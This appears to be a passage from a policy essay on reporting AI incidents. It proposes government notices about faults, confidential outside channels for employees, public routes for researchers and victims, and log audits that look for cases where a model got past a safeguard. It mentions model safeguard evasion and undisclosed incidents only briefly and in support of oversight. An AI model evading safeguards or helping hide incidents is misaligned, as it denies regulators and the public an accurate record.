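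The government should also be able to share what it learns. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting this. An emergency agency in Illinois may receive a report with national security implications that it lacks the expertise to assess, and other developers can't check for a fault they have never heard of. Within days, the government could send developers a notice that describes the fault without naming the company or revealing enough for a hacker to exploit it.

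Employees need a way to report incidents without going through their company, because a company that wants to keep an incident quiet will not forward their reports. An outside body without power to punish could receive these reports in confidence, remove names and call people back with questions. It should also accept reports from contractors and staff of outside testing firms. Experience at Veterans Affairs hospitals suggests that most people would still report internally, so the outside body might receive few reports. It could still be worth having for an engineer whose managers have dismissed a warning.

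Outside researchers and victims usually discover incidents from their effects. They need a contact at the developer who will answer them, somewhere else to go if the developer doesn't, and freedom to publish after a reasonable wait. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its emergency office has to review only developers' reports. The wiki posts would probably not have qualified as critical safety incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged them only after a public report. A confidentiality rule that prevented researchers from publishing such findings would have removed the pressure that led to that acknowledgment.

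None of these channels would show how many incidents remain hidden, but auditors could check directly using logs. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers and publication of the redacted results. Auditors there or elsewhere could take a random sample of test logs, look for cases where a model got past a safeguard, and compare them with the incidents the company has reported. INPO's inspectors already make this kind of comparison at nuclear plants.
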